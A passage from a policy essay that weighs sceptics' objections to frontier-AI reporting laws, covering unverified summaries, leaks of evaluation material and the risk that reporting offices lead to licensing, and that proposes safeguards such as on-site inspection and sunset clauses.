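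A sceptic who accepts all of this could still oppose reporting duties, first because the reports may be poor. Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in California's or New York's law for verifying the summaries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its compliance with the California and EU rules, applies the company's risk process to released models. It applies that process to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. This looks like a narrow reading of California's SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk from internal use generally, but nobody in the state government is known to have challenged it. Khan points out that an audit of whether a company follows its own framework doesn't test whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified.

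Paperwork that no one checks can be worse than none if it reassures officials. Outside review does not fully remove this danger. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. The public may assume that they reviewed material they had no time to read.

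METR could criticize Anthropic's February report on automated research because the company had written down its reasoning and shown it to outsiders. This supports adding reviewers to the reporting laws much more strongly than repealing them.

Leaks are a more awkward problem, because better verification makes them more likely. A thief would learn little from a one-page summary but a great deal from test data, transcripts and a list of weaknesses, and foreign governments would have reason to target whoever held that material. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies feared evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and that information the companies consider crucial secrets can overlap with the facts needed to judge risk. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

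On-site inspection reduces the exposure because the inspector reads the material inside the company and takes away only conclusions. Some exposure remains, since inspectors remember what they read. A rule that kept evaluators from moving straight to a competitor would help, but it would put some burden on a field with very few qualified people.

The sceptic's best argument against reporting duties is that they are a first step to control. A reporting law creates an office, a staff, a list of companies and a set of thresholds, all of which a licensing body would need, and the staff will want to use the information they collect. Some supporters intend roughly this. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments "prepare to regulate" by gathering information, protecting whistleblowers and writing definitions that officials can update faster than statutes. They want to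 avoid overregulation in the short term and expect the burden on companies to be negligible, but they also want the government ready to act "decisively" later. Anyone who thinks later controls would be a mistake has a consistent reason to oppose preparing for them.

How much this matters depends on what governments do without the information. The June export-control halt on two Anthropic models did not need a federal AI reporting law, and Biden's reporting requirement ended without becoming a licensing requirement. Neither case shows what a permanent office would do over ten or twenty years. Congress could lower the risk by requiring a new statute before anyone could turn a duty to report into a duty to get permission, and by setting an expiry date for the reporting duty. Winter and Bullock's flexible definitions would have to stay within those limits, which would make them somewhat less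 useful.
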